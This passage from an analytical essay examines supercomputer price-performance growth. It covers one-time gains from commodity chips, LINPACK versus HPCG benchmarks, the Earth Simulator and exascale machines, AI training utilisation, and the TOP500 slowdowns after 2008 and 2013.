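A one-time gain is a jump in compute per dollar, or in compute used, that cannot be repeated. Suppose custom and mass-market chips both improve 1.5x a year in price-performance, and mass-market chips always cost a tenth as much for the same speed. An owner buys custom machines at first and switches to mass-market ones in year 5.

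| Year | Custom chips | Mass-market chips | What the owner buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76 | 76 |
| 10 | 58 | 577 | 577 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 33,253 | 33,253 |

Over the first ten years the owner's price-performance rises 577-fold, or 1.89x a year, although no chip improved faster than 1.5x a year. Over the next ten years it rises 58-fold. An analyst who extends the 1.89x rate to year 20 predicts another 577-fold rise, which is ten times too high because it counts the gain from changing chips a second time. Fitting a line through all eleven yearly values from year 0 to year 10 makes the error worse, because the jump from changing chips falls in the middle. The fitted rate is 2.05x a year, which predicts a rise of about 1,330-fold over the next decade.

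The Cray-1 matched the Apple II on price-performance, but mass-market chips improved faster and were ahead by around tenfold by the late 1990s. A buyer who switched therefore gained whatever lead these chips had built up by then. Buyers also switched at different times, first to the processors and later to the networks, so growth was unusually steep for a decade, with no visible step in the data.

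The flagship prices allow a rough estimate of the one-time gain. From the X-MP/48 to ASCI Red, price-performance rose about 1,000-fold in 11 years. The National Research Council found that the floating-point speed of microprocessors grew 1.59x a year between 1988 and 2004. If the price per processor stayed the same, 11 years of growth at that rate would improve price-performance 164-fold, leaving a factor of about six for the one-time gain. This is a little below the Beowulfs' eight- to twelvefold advantage, as expected given ASCI Red's custom network. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on two machines and a growth rate for single chips.

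After the change, price-performance grew more slowly, rising 1.68x a year from ASCI Red to Jaguar, which was closer to the microprocessor's own rate than to the earlier 1.88x. Another jump required a new, cheaper source of arithmetic, which GPUs and then lower precision in AI chips later provided.

### What the cheap machines lacked

The argument against clusters is that they were cheap partly because their makers had left out expensive parts. Many scientific programs do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so memory speed limits how fast they run. The National Research Council compared how many 64-bit numbers three processors could fetch from memory for each operation at peak speed. The figure was 0.11 for an Intel Xeon, 0.33 for a Cray X1 and 0.5 for an NEC SX-6, the type used in the Earth Simulator.

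Suppose a Xeon cluster cost a tenth as much as an SX-6 machine per peak operation. It had less than a quarter of the memory bandwidth per operation, so for a program limited by bandwidth, the SX-6 would cost only 2.2 times as much as the cluster. The cluster could even cost more for a program that jumped around in memory, because the Xeon fetched data in blocks of up to 16 numbers and such a program might use only one number from each block. If the SX-6 wasted no bandwidth on that program, the cluster would cost about seven times as much for the same work.

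Networks had a similar weakness. On a cluster with Ethernet, sending data to another node could take 10,000 clock cycles, while well-designed custom machines had reached distant memory in about 600. Faster networks narrowed the gap but cost more. Sterling and Savarese put Ethernet at under a quarter of a Beowulf's cost, and Myrinet, with about ten times the bandwidth, at half. Going from a quarter to a half raises the price of the whole cluster by 50 percent, which reduces a tenfold price-performance advantage to about sevenfold. They conceded that comparing price with peak speed distorts the result, and that the tenfold difference would probably not hold if price were compared with network bandwidth instead.

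The National Research Council estimated that LINPACK overstates the performance of commodity machines relative to custom ones by at least a factor of two. It still judged clusters about ten times as cost-effective as custom machines for programs that need little communication between processors, and adequate for a large part of scientific computing. It worried about a few important applications, many in national security, where a quick answer could justify a higher price. Companies would not build high-bandwidth processors for such a small market without government support, and two of the three Japanese makers had already stopped building them. Network Computing (2004) reported the council's conclusion as a warning that the government relied too heavily on clusters.

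McCalpin's doubt about memory turned out to be right. From 1995 the bandwidth of mass-market memory systems grew only 1.23x a year. The National Research Council attributed this to PC and server buyers, who would not pay for faster memory chips even though they were technically possible. At these rates, a microprocessor's arithmetic becomes about 100 times as fast in ten years, and its memory bandwidth 8 times as high. Programs that depend on memory gained much less from the move to mass-market chips than the price per gigaflop/s implies, and their speed grew more slowly afterwards.

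## The Earth Simulator, Fugaku and El Capitan: benchmark speed and useful work

Scientific programs may have fallen steadily further behind peak speed as computers grew. If so, price-performance rose less than peak speeds suggest, and spending accounted for more of the growth in useful work. LINPACK is a poor test of this because, as Strohmaier and colleagues concede, memory performance has very little effect on its results.

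### Why LINPACK hardly tests memory

To solve *n* equations, LINPACK does ⅔*n*³ operations on only *n*² numbers. With ten million equations, that is more than six million operations per number. The software therefore divides the numbers into square blocks that fit in the fast memory on the chip, where each number can be used many times. Multiplying one 256-by-256 block by another takes 33.6 million operations, while the two blocks and their product contain about 197,000 numbers. The chip does about 170 operations for every number it moves to or from main memory, so slow main memory hardly delays it.

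Dongarra, Luszczek and Heroux point out that LINPACK dates from the late 1970s, when arithmetic was slow compared with moving data. In *Toward a new metric for ranking high performance computing systems*, Heroux wrote that by 2013 it was becoming an unreliable guide for a growing number of important applications. He and his colleagues proposed a second benchmark, HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradient).

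HPCG solves a sparse system of equations, in which each unknown appears in only a few equations. Engineers get such systems when they divide an ocean or a car body into small cells that affect only their neighbours. In HPCG, each equation links a cell to at most 26 others. The program starts from a guess and improves it in repeated passes. It does one multiplication and one addition for each coefficient it reads from memory. Processors also swap values with their neighbours and add up totals across the whole machine, which tests the network.

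Suppose a chip has a peak of 60 trillion operations per second and can read 5 trillion bytes per second from memory. Each coefficient takes 12 bytes, eight for the number and four for its position. The chip can therefore read about 0.42 trillion coefficients per second, enough for 0.83 trillion operations at two operations each, or 1.4 percent of its peak. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would double its peak but would not improve its HPCG result.

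The largest machines get results about this low. The table combines June 2026 results from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) with early results from HPCG (2014) and, for the K computer, from RIKEN (2014), the institute that ran it.

| Machine | Year of HPCG result or list | LINPACK, petaflop/s | HPCG, petaflop/s | HPCG as a share of LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2026 | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 2026 | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
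| Frontier | 2026 | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 2026 | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 2026 | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| CHIE-4 | 2026 | 135 | 3.8 | 2.8% |
| Tianhe-2 | 2014 | 33.9 | 0.58 | 1.7% |
| K computer | 2014 | 10.5 | 0.46 | 4.4% |

El Capitan is 4.1 times as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK but only 9 percent faster on HPCG. Fujitsu gave Fugaku's processor fast memory and moderately fast arithmetic, having also favoured balance in the K computer. At the prices given earlier, price-performance rose 4.4-fold from Fugaku to El Capitan on LINPACK and about 1.2-fold on HPCG. The HPCG gain is doubtful because Fugaku's price includes the cost of developing its processor. Without that cost, Fugaku's hardware may have been better value than El Capitan's for programs like HPCG.

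A machine's HPCG score can also be a high share of its LINPACK score because its 64-bit arithmetic is slow. CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine with Nvidia B200 chips, ranked 21st on LINPACK and eighth on HPCG in June 2026. Nvidia designed these chips mainly for AI, which needs fast memory but little 64-bit arithmetic. If a maker halved a chip's 64-bit speed and kept the same memory, that share would nearly double without any program running faster.

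Many programs achieve higher speeds than HPCG, which is a demanding test. In Sandia LabNews' *Benchmark developed by Mike Heroux gains adherents*, Heroux describes HPCG and LINPACK as bookends, with the performance of real programs somewhere between them.

### A low share and a falling share

LINPACK overstates the growth in a program's speed only if the program's share of LINPACK speed falls, however low that share is. A program that always runs at 2 percent of LINPACK speed becomes 1,000 times as fast when LINPACK speed rises 1,000-fold. Each useful operation costs 50 times as much as a benchmark operation at both dates, so the factor of 50 cancels out of any growth rate. If the share falls from 2 percent to 1 percent in the meantime, the program becomes only 500 times as fast.

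For the leading machines, HPCG speed as a share of LINPACK speed has fallen moderately since 2014. The Chinese machine Tianhe-2 led both rankings in June 2014, and LineShine led both in June 2026. Between them, LINPACK speed rose 65-fold, or 1.42x a year, and HPCG speed rose 38-fold, or 1.35x a year. Measured against HPCG, LINPACK therefore overstated the growth by a factor of 1.7 over twelve years. The true fall in the share may be slightly larger, because operators were still learning to tune HPCG in 2014. The K computer's HPCG result, for example, improved by 8 percent between June and December of that year.

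Over shorter periods, either LINPACK or HPCG speed can grow faster. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*, compared the lists of November 2018 and November 2022. The top LINPACK speed rose 7.68-fold and the top HPCG speed 5.47-fold. But for the top five machines on each list, HPCG speed rose 6.11-fold and LINPACK speed 5.26-fold, and HPCG also grew faster for the top 15.

Programs that access memory irregularly may have gained much less. The Graph500 list ranks computers by how many links per second they follow when searching a network of linked data, rather than by arithmetic speed. Growth factors given by Benhari and colleagues imply that the top Graph500 speed rose only 4.3-fold between 2014 and 2022 (1.20x a year), while the top LINPACK speed rose 33-fold (1.55x a year). Some of the difference may come from which systems are entered, since the search is poorly suited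 to GPUs and the whole list had only 231 systems in late 2023.

HPCG results also begin too late to cover the years when microprocessors replaced vector machines. Memory bandwidth lagged badly in those years, so the share may have fallen faster than it has since.

### The Earth Simulator

The Earth Simulator, completed in Yokohama in February 2002, shows what paying for memory bandwidth could achieve. It had 640 nodes with eight vector processors per node, and each processor had a peak of 8 gigaflop/s, according to JAMA, the Japanese car makers' association. Its total peak was therefore 41 teraflop/s. It ran LINPACK at 35.9 teraflop/s, 88 percent of its peak and five times the speed of the previous leader, ASCI White.

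The Earth Simulator's developers wanted it for climate research. A model of the global atmosphere reached a record 26.6 teraflop/s, or 65 percent of peak, in a run of only ten time steps. A complete simulated day ran at 23.9 teraflop/s, or 58 percent of peak. The model describes winds and temperatures as sums of waves around the globe, which produces long, regular calculations that suit vector processors. An ocean model on 188 of the nodes reached 23 percent of their combined peak, and the average for practical applications was about 30 percent.

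Those are high percentages, but the Earth Simulator cost three to five times as much per peak gigaflop/s as large microprocessor machines of its time. A program that ran at 65 percent of peak on the Earth Simulator was therefore better value there only if it would have run below a threshold of 13 to 22 percent of peak on a microprocessor machine. For a program that reached 30 percent on the Earth Simulator, the threshold was 6 to 10 percent.

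ASCI Blue Pacific, a large microprocessor machine, simulated turbulence in a gas at 1.18 teraflop/s in 1999. In 2023 dollars, it cost about $151,000 for each gigaflop/s it sustained on that program, 6.8 times the Earth Simulator's $22,000 on its atmospheric model. The price-performance of large microprocessor machines was improving 1.68x a year, so a newer one could have been expected to close that gap in three to four years, about the time between the two machines. The Earth Simulator's efficiency therefore roughly made up for its price on these programs. The comparison is loose because the programs were different and some sources put the Earth Simulator's price higher.

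Later microprocessor machines reached similar shares of their LINPACK speed on selected programs. Strohmaier and colleagues list three prize-winning runs on the Earth Simulator from 2002 to 2004, which averaged 43 percent of its LINPACK speed. Three on IBM's BlueGene/L from 2005 to 2007 averaged 45 percent. BlueGene/L used many slow, low-power processors, but its fastest run, a calculation of the electrons in heavy metals, was nearly eight times as fast as the Earth Simulator's atmospheric model.

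The Earth Simulator's successor started work in March 2009 and reached 122 teraflop/s on LINPACK, 93 percent of its peak, according to the *LINPACK* page of JAMSTEC, which operates it. That same year, Jaguar ran a materials simulation at 1,030 teraflop/s, more than eight times the new vector machine's benchmark speed.

### Gordon Bell Prize programs

These runs all won or competed for the Gordon Bell Prize, which the Association for Computing Machinery has awarded each year since 1987 for outstanding performance on a real application. Strohmaier and colleagues used the prize to defend LINPACK. For each year from 1993 to 2014, they compared the winner's speed with the LINPACK speed of the top machine on the November list. The winners averaged 50 percent of that speed, or 45 percent without the outliers. The winning speeds grew 1.85x a year, against 1.89x for the top machines. Strohmaier and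 colleagues concluded that LINPACK was still a reasonably close upper bound on what applications could achieve, and that a more balanced benchmark would hardly change the long-term trend.

Over 21 years, the small difference between the two rates implies that the winners' share fell by about a third. The individual results roughly agree. Without the outliers, the share averaged 52 percent in the first ten years and 42 percent in the last ten. But top LINPACK speed rose about 640,000-fold at the fitted rate, so losing a third removes only about 3 percent of the growth, measured in doublings.

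The yearly ratios are rough. Strohmaier and colleagues divided by the speed of the top machine even when the winner had used a slower one. In 2012 a simulation on the K computer ran at 42 percent of that machine's LINPACK speed, but the ratio is 25 percent because they divided by Titan's. The 2014 winner had no FLOP/s figure, so they substituted the fastest finalist, a simulation of the Milky Way on Titan. It ran at 24.8 petaflop/s, 41 percent above Titan's LINPACK speed, probably because it used 32-bit numbers for much of the work.

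Prize winners are also a favourable sample. Teams spend months preparing an entry and have an incentive to choose a program that does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. A program that runs at 2 percent of peak is unlikely to compete, so the prize results could have looked the same even if ordinary programs had fallen from 10 percent of peak to 2 percent. The results are good evidence that the best programs kept up with LINPACK, but only weak evidence that other programs did.

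From the Earth Simulator's atmospheric model to the 2026 winner, the speed of Gordon Bell Prize programs grew 1.58x a year, the same rate as LINPACK speed. The 2026 program simulated the part of an enzyme that turns nitrogen into ammonia, and sustained 1.456 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic on LineShine, according to *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* (Swayne, 2026). The team gives this as 58.9 percent of peak, which apparently refers only to the nodes it used. It is 53 percent of the whole machine's peak and 66 percent of its LINPACK speed. Yet LineShine runs HPCG at only 22 petaflop/s, about 66 times slower than the enzyme simulation.

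### Spending's share of useful growth

Spending's share of growth is about the same for programs like the prize winners as for peak speed, but it can be much larger for programs that depend on memory.

From Summit to El Capitan, the price rose 2.4-fold, and spending accounted for 33 percent of the growth in peak speed. Benhari and colleagues report that the top HPCG result rose 5.47-fold between 2018, when Summit led, and 2022, when Fugaku did, which puts Summit at about 2.9 petaflop/s. El Capitan is about six times as fast on HPCG, and spending accounts for 49 percent of that growth. Price-performance grew 1.16x a year on HPCG, compared with 1.34x on peak speed. Summit's price is uncertain, and if it was $300 million, spending's share of the growth in peak speed falls from 33 to 26 percent.

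The choice of benchmark makes little difference to the share of growth since the Cray-1A that came from spending. No HPCG result exists for the Cray, but it could not have run any program faster than its peak of 160 megaflop/s. Comparing that peak with El Capitan's HPCG speed gives the lowest possible estimate of growth in HPCG speed, about 110 million-fold. Spending would account for only 14 percent of that growth, against 11 percent when peak speeds are used for both machines.

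### The share of peak speed in AI training

Training an AI model is closer to LINPACK than to HPCG because it consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and the chips apply each parameter to many words at a time. The chips still lose time when they wait for data from other chips or run steps with little arithmetic.

Developers usually report model FLOP utilisation. They calculate how many operations the model needs, divide by the training time, and compare the result with the chips' combined peak speed. Google reported 46 percent for its language model PaLM in 2022, and estimated 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. Meta reported 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 with 8,192 GPUs, 41 percent with 16,384, and 38 percent when it trained the model on very long texts. The 40 percent that Pilz and colleagues assume is in the middle of Meta's range.

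These percentages also depend on which calculations they include. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Including this repeated work raises Google's figure for PaLM to 58 percent, although the model trains no faster.

At 40 percent utilisation, each useful operation costs 2.5 times as much as the peak speed implies. Colossus's hardware cost about 3.5 cents per gigaflop/s of 16-bit peak speed, or about 9 cents per gigaflop/s of actual training. If utilisation stays near 40 percent, adjusting for it doesn't change growth rates. But utilisation roughly doubled between GPT-3 and Llama 3, which raised the amount of training that a given peak speed could deliver by about 18 percent a year. Peak speed therefore understated the growth in useful work in those years, whereas it overstated the growth measured by HPCG.

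A mixed-precision version of LINPACK gives a rough comparison for government machines. El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflop/s on it and LineShine 7.9, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). El Capitan is therefore about twice as fast on this benchmark, although it is slower than LineShine on both standard LINPACK and HPCG. Its result is about 38 percent of its 16-bit peak. This is similar to Meta's figures, but partly by coincidence, because the benchmark solves equations rather than training a model.

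Utilisation can also fall when developers switch to lower precision. Suppose a cluster trains at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, and its owner replaces it with an equally priced one whose 8-bit peak is twice as high. Training runs only 1.5 times as fast, because some steps still need 16 bits and the network is no faster, so utilisation drops to 30 percent of the new peak. An analyst comparing peak speeds would report that price-performance had doubled, although the owner got only 1.5 times as much training for the same money.

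## The TOP500 slowdown after 2008

Flagship prices cover only about a dozen machines. The TOP500 lists 500 at a time, including mid-sized computers at universities and companies, so it is a better record of the period when owners largely stopped building bigger machines. It doesn't include prices, so researchers have had to estimate spending from the size of the machines.

### Sockets and speed per socket

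The speed of the last-ranked system grew 1.91x a year until 2008, then more slowly. To find out why, Strohmaier and colleagues counted processor sockets, because a socket holds one processor package regardless of how many cores it has. They counted only systems new to each list and left out vector machines and machines with accelerators such as GPUs, whose chips are too different from ordinary processors for a fair count.

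| Growth per year | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sockets per new system | 1.29x | 1.07x |
| LINPACK speed per socket | 1.45x | 1.45x |
| The two multiplied | 1.87x | 1.55x |
| Speed of the last-ranked system | 1.91x | 1.55x |

After 2008, processors kept improving at the same pace, but the number of sockets per machine grew much more slowly. On a logarithmic scale, added sockets account for 41 percent of the growth in speed before 2008 and 15 percent afterward. Strohmaier and colleagues calculated that speed had been rising about 1,000-fold every 11 years and would rise about 100-fold at the new rate. Over 11 years, the number of sockets would grow 16-fold at the old rate and twofold at the new one, which explains most of the tenfold difference in speed.

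The close match between the last two rows is partly luck, since the socket figures are averages for new machines and the bottom row follows a single rank. Leaving out systems with accelerators may also have exaggerated the halt. When a laboratory replaced a large conventional machine with a GPU system, its sockets dropped out of the average. Khan and colleagues counted 19 systems with accelerators in 2011 and 139 in late 2018. The same method would now miss most of the computing on the list, since such systems provided 86 percent of its peak speed by November 2025, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025).

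### Why sockets are a poor measure of dollars

Summit has 9,216 ordinary processors and 27,648 GPUs, while Fugaku has 158,976 ordinary processors and no GPUs. Fugaku has 17 times as many ordinary processors but cost only about 2.6 times as much. In 2023 dollars, Summit cost about $26,000 per ordinary processor, a figure that also covers three GPUs for each one, and Fugaku cost at least $3,900. LineShine has no accelerators either. Its core count implies 45,360 processors of 304 cores each, which is fewer than a third as many processors as Fugaku has, but it is five times as fast.

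Prices also change for ordinary processors. Suppose the inflation-adjusted cost per socket, including memory and network, fell 5 percent a year before 2008 and rose 5 percent a year afterwards as makers added cores. Spending per machine would then have grown 1.23x a year before 2008 and 1.12x a year after, a slowdown less than half as large as the one in socket growth. For spending growth not to have slowed, the yearly growth factor for cost per socket would have had to be 1.21 times as high after 2008 as before. Such a large shift is unlikely for mass-market processors, so slower budget growth probably explains some of the slowdown.

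Flagship prices suggest a different explanation. They rose 4 to 5 percent a year both before and after the break, while growth in price-performance slowed from 1.75x to 1.59x a year. If the rest of the list followed the same pattern, much of the slowdown came from slower growth in the speed a dollar could buy, even though each socket kept improving as before. If the rest of the list differed, smaller buyers cut back while the big laboratories kept spending. Telling which happened would require prices for ordinary machines on the list, which TOP500 doesn't collect.

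If the cost per socket held steady before 2008, spending accounted for 41 percent of the growth in that period, as calculated above. Its share would have exceeded half only if that cost had risen by more than about 6 percent a year after inflation.

### Growth from 2018 to November 2026

The rates since 2018 come from the June 2018 figures in Strohmaier's slides and the November 2026 list as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

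| | June 1993 | June 2018 | November 2026 | Growth per year, 1993–2018 | Growth per year, 2018–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 systems | 1.17 teraflop/s | 1.21 exaflop/s | 19.57 exaflop/s | 1.74x | 1.39x |
| First system | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 122 petaflop/s | 2,198 petaflop/s | 1.79x | 1.41x |
| Last system | 422 megaflop/s | 716 teraflop/s | 2.86 petaflop/s | 1.78x | 1.18x |

The list's total performance did not slow until June 2013, five years after that of the last-ranked system. After the 2020 supercomputing conference, Strohmaier said the total had grown about 40 percent a year since 2013, according to Data Center Knowledge. The table shows nearly the same growth, 1.39x a year, so the total has grown at about the same rate for 13 years.

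Whether this rate matches Moore's law depends on which version of the law is used. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, found that growth since 2013 fits Moore's law exactly, taking the law to mean a doubling every two years, or 1.41x a year. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, wrote that growth had fallen below Moore's law, which is true if the law means 1.59x a year, the version Strohmaier and colleagues use.

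Strohmaier and colleagues put the performance of the last system on the list at 165 teraflop/s in 2015, which means it grew 1.63x a year over the next three years. The drop to 1.18x a year is therefore a second slowdown, separate from the one in 2008.

Part of this second slowdown comes from the drop in the number of Chinese systems on the list. In June 2018 there were about 205, or 41 percent of the list. In November 2026 there were 18, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). If the other 187 had been replaced by faster machines and their owners had kept submitting results, they would have pushed everything below about 313th place off the list. The machine in 312th place in June 2026 ran at 4.66 petaflop/s. If it had been the last system on the list, the last system's speed would have grown 1.26x a year since 2018. The missing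 Chinese machines explain only about a quarter of the fall from 1.55x to 1.18x.

The 500th-ranked system has now lost nearly all of the lead over Moore's law it had built up before 2008. If its speed had doubled every 18 months since 1993, it would have reached 2.1 petaflop/s, not far below its actual speed. At 1.91x a year, it would have reached about one exaflop/s. The top-ranked system has kept more of its lead. Khan and colleagues calculated that Summit was 18 times as fast as it would have been if speeds had doubled every 18 months from the top system of 1993. For LineShine the factor is about 7.

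### Fewer new machines

Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 systems on each six-monthly list were new, a rate that would replace the whole list in 16 months. The November 2025 list had 45 new systems, and the November 2026 list had 27, which TOP500 called the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". At that rate, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years.

The TOP500 total rose from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflop/s between November 2025 and June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and by another 4.4 percent between June and November. LineShine contributed well over half of the June increase. The total grew 1.31x over the full year, but would have grown only 1.16x without LineShine.

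The entry level rose 7.3 percent between June and November 2026, about its usual pace since 2018. A few new machines are enough to raise it, because the systems near the bottom of the list have similar speeds and each new one pushes the slowest system off.

### The recession and flat budgets

Some observers at first blamed the recession that began in 2007 for the slowdown. The Next Platform (2019) rejected this explanation because growth stayed slow long after the economy had recovered.

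Market forecasts also suggest slower growth in spending, not a collapse. Feldman reported that in 2012 the analysts at Hyperion expected spending on supercomputer servers to grow 7.3 percent a year, and that in 2017 they still expected 5.8 percent. Both figures are presumably before adjusting for inflation.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Strohmaier's own explanation, given at a conference in 2019, was the end of Dennard scaling. Robert Dennard predicted in 1974 that a chip's power per unit of area would stay constant as its transistors shrank. The power a circuit uses for switching is proportional to

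capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 70 percent, its capacitance and voltage also fall to 70 percent, and its clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses half as much power, and twice as many fit on the chip, so the chip can do nearly three times the work at the same power.

This stopped working in the mid-2000s, when transistors had become so small that they leaked current and engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. At a constant voltage, shrinking the transistors and speeding up the clock in this way doubles the chip's power consumption, so chipmakers turned from faster cores to more cores. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) dates the end of this scaling to 2005 and adds that cooling then began to dominate the cost and performance of a system.

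Buyers may have noticed the change in chips even though LINPACK speed per socket kept growing at a steady 1.45x a year, because LINPACK divides its work among cores unusually well and many commercial programs don't. If a tenth of a program's work must run in sequence, going from two cores to four makes it only 1.7 times as fast, while doubling the clock speed makes it twice as fast. According to The Next Platform, Strohmaier argued that commercial buyers, who own most of the machines near the bottom of the list, were the most sensitive to this, and that some postponed their purchases while others bought less speed than they once would have. The timing fits, since growth in the last system's speed slowed within about three years of the change in chips. But this remains a conjecture about buyers' motives, which LINPACK results can't test.

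### Power and machine size

The end of Dennard scaling also made it harder to compensate by building larger machines. If the number of sockets grows 1.29x a year and each socket uses the same power, a machine needs 16 times the power after 11 years. Feldman reported that the largest power draw on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 megawatts in 2017. Spending more on electricity leaves less money for hardware, and a centre that reaches the limit of its building has to build a new one, rent computing elsewhere or wait for more efficient chips.

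Power is also a useful measure of machine size because, unlike a socket count, it includes accelerators. Benhari and colleagues found that the average power consumption of the top 25 systems was almost constant from 2014 to 2018 and then rose until 2023. This supports the view that the machines stopped growing, at least in those four years. Khan and colleagues found that median energy efficiency improved 1.2x from one list to the next, or about 1.44x a year. A centre with a fixed power supply could therefore expect speed to grow about as fast as the list total has grown since 2013.

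Growth in the top system's speed has since depended on more power again. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, 4.8 times the 8.8 that Summit drew in June 2018, and this increase accounts for slightly more than half of the growth in speed. The efficiency of the most efficient machine on the list rose only 12 percent between 2023 and 2026, from 65.4 to 73.3 gigaflop/s per watt.

Larger machines were still physically possible. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI clusters doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, and Colossus needed about 300 megawatts. The companies building these clusters used chips with the same power problem, but their budgets grew fast enough to cover the electricity and buildings. A laboratory with a fixed budget had to accept a smaller machine or wait longer when power costs rose.

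### Saving up and keeping machines longer

The big laboratories reacted later than commercial buyers, which would explain why growth in the list's total performance slowed only in 2013. Strohmaier argued that these laboratories have fairly stable annual budgets and save for an extra year or two when a new machine would not be enough of an improvement. Suppose a laboratory sets aside $50 million a year and buys a $200 million machine every four years. If it waits six years instead, it can spend $300 million on a machine without increasing its annual budget. The prices of the largest machines can therefore rise even when budgets don't.

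The list became more top-heavy in those years. According to Khan and colleagues, the gap between the top system and the median was widest in June 2013, at almost 400-fold, and had narrowed to just over 100-fold by 2018. Laboratories were also switching to accelerators between 2008 and 2013, and The Next Platform suggested that this made up for some of the lost clock speed. Because the switch was a one-time gain, it could only delay the slowdown.

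The average age of a system on the list doubled from 7.6 months to more than 15 between 2008 and 2013, then levelled off. If all owners keep their machines longer but each new machine is as fast as it would have been anyway, performance on the list falls behind its trend once and then grows at its old rate. At growth of 1.91x a year, a delay of seven and a half months lowers performance by a factor of about 1.5. The last system on the list fell short of its old trend by a factor of about 2.8 by 2013, so longer use explains at most two fifths of the shortfall. Longer use can't explain the slower growth in sockets, because Strohmaier and colleagues counted only new machines.

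According to Benhari and colleagues, only about 100 new systems a year have entered the TOP500 since 2020. They inferred that an average machine stays on the list for about five years, and expected the average stay to remain stable. The November 2026 list had 27 new systems, so the average stay may have started to lengthen again.

### Waiting for exascale

Some buyers may have delayed purchases in the 2010s because they knew that exascale machines were coming. If so, the top of the list should have grown slowly for a while and then caught up. There is some sign of this in the speed of the top system, which grew 1.29x a year from Tianhe-2 in 2013 to Summit in 2018, and 1.41x a year from Summit to LineShine. But the second rate is still far below the 1.79x average of the list's first 25 years, so very little of the lost growth came back. A company buying a machine that would rank 500th would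 also have had little reason to wait for one several hundred times as fast.

### Competition from AI companies

TOP500 blames the AI boom for the low number of new systems in 2026, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). TOP500 says memory and other components have become hard to get, but technical progress has not slowed. Five American companies owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Governments had already lost influence over the computing market with the rise of smartphones and cloud computing, according to *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (2022). This left public laboratories with little bargaining power when supplies ran short.

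A shortage can slow growth even if laboratories spend the same amount, because higher prices reduce what each dollar buys. The shortage may help explain why the total without LineShine, which uses Chinese processors, grew only 1.16x in the last year. But it came far too late to cause the breaks of 2008 and 2013, and the total was still growing 1.40x a year between June 2018 and November 2025.

A single list with 27 new systems is also weak evidence of a lasting change. Public laboratories buy in cycles, and The Next Platform noted in 2025 that the US Energy Department was funding nine new machines over the next few years. If several of them arrived together, the total would rise sharply.

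### Machines missing from the list

Owners submit their own results, and Benhari and colleagues point out that almost nobody checks them independently. In November 2025, The Next Platform reported that China's national laboratories and the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, home of Blue Waters, were boycotting the list. Shenzhen's national centre has since submitted LineShine, but TOP500 received no other big system from China for the November 2026 list. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is one of the few large company machines on the list.

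The AI clusters missing from the TOP500 list now have far more computing power than all the machines on it. According to ITPro, the two biggest sites, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have the computing power of 2.12 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the two sites have a combined peak of 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about 48 times El Capitan's. El Capitan provides 9 percent of the list's total LINPACK speed. If every other machine gained as much from 16-bit arithmetic as El Capitan does, the entire list would have less than a quarter of the two sites' computing power.

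These omissions don't undermine the evidence for a slowdown in 2008, since Strohmaier and colleagues found it in the size of listed machines, long before AI clusters existed. The omissions matter more for the years since 2018. The 1.39x growth of the total mostly describes public laboratories and ordinary commercial users, whose budgets were growing slowly if at all. In the same period, the leading AI clusters grew 2.5x a year, and the number of chips in each grew 1.6x a year, faster than sockets had grown even before 2008.

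## The exascale machines under fixed power and cost limits

Roadrunner passed one petaflop/s in 2008, 11 years after ASCI Red passed one teraflop/s. At the same pace, a machine would have reached one exaflop/s in 2019, but the first to do so on the TOP500 was Frontier, in June 2022. Forecasters had recorded their reasoning in unusual detail, including the power and price limits they expected an exascale machine to meet.

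### The forecasts and a bet

In 2007 DARPA asked about twenty specialists, led by Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame, whether computers could become 1,000 times as capable by 2015. In its 2008 report (reprinted in Richards and Campbell, *Extreme Scale Computing Studies*, 2010), the group wrote that one might hope for an exascale system "as early as 2015" if progress kept accelerating, but gave reasons to doubt it. Meeting that date would have required growth of 2.7x a year, compared with an average of 1.87x a year during the previous thousandfold increase.

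Later dates soon replaced 2015. The US Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, the report of a December 2009 workshop, covered the obstacles to building exascale computers by 2018. In *Hardware Evolution Trends of Extreme Scale Computing*, Kogge (2011) expected ordinary progress to reach exascale around 2020 at the earliest. According to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist and a member of Kogge's group, thought an exascale machine was "very likely" by 2020 but was less sure that Americans would build it.

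Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an editor of the TOP500, bet $1,000 that no exascale machine would exist by 2019. Thomas Lippert, who ran the supercomputing centre at Jülich in Germany, took the other side and doubled the stakes in June 2011. Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future* reported that Simon was doubtful then largely because he saw too little room in American budgets to develop the technology in time.

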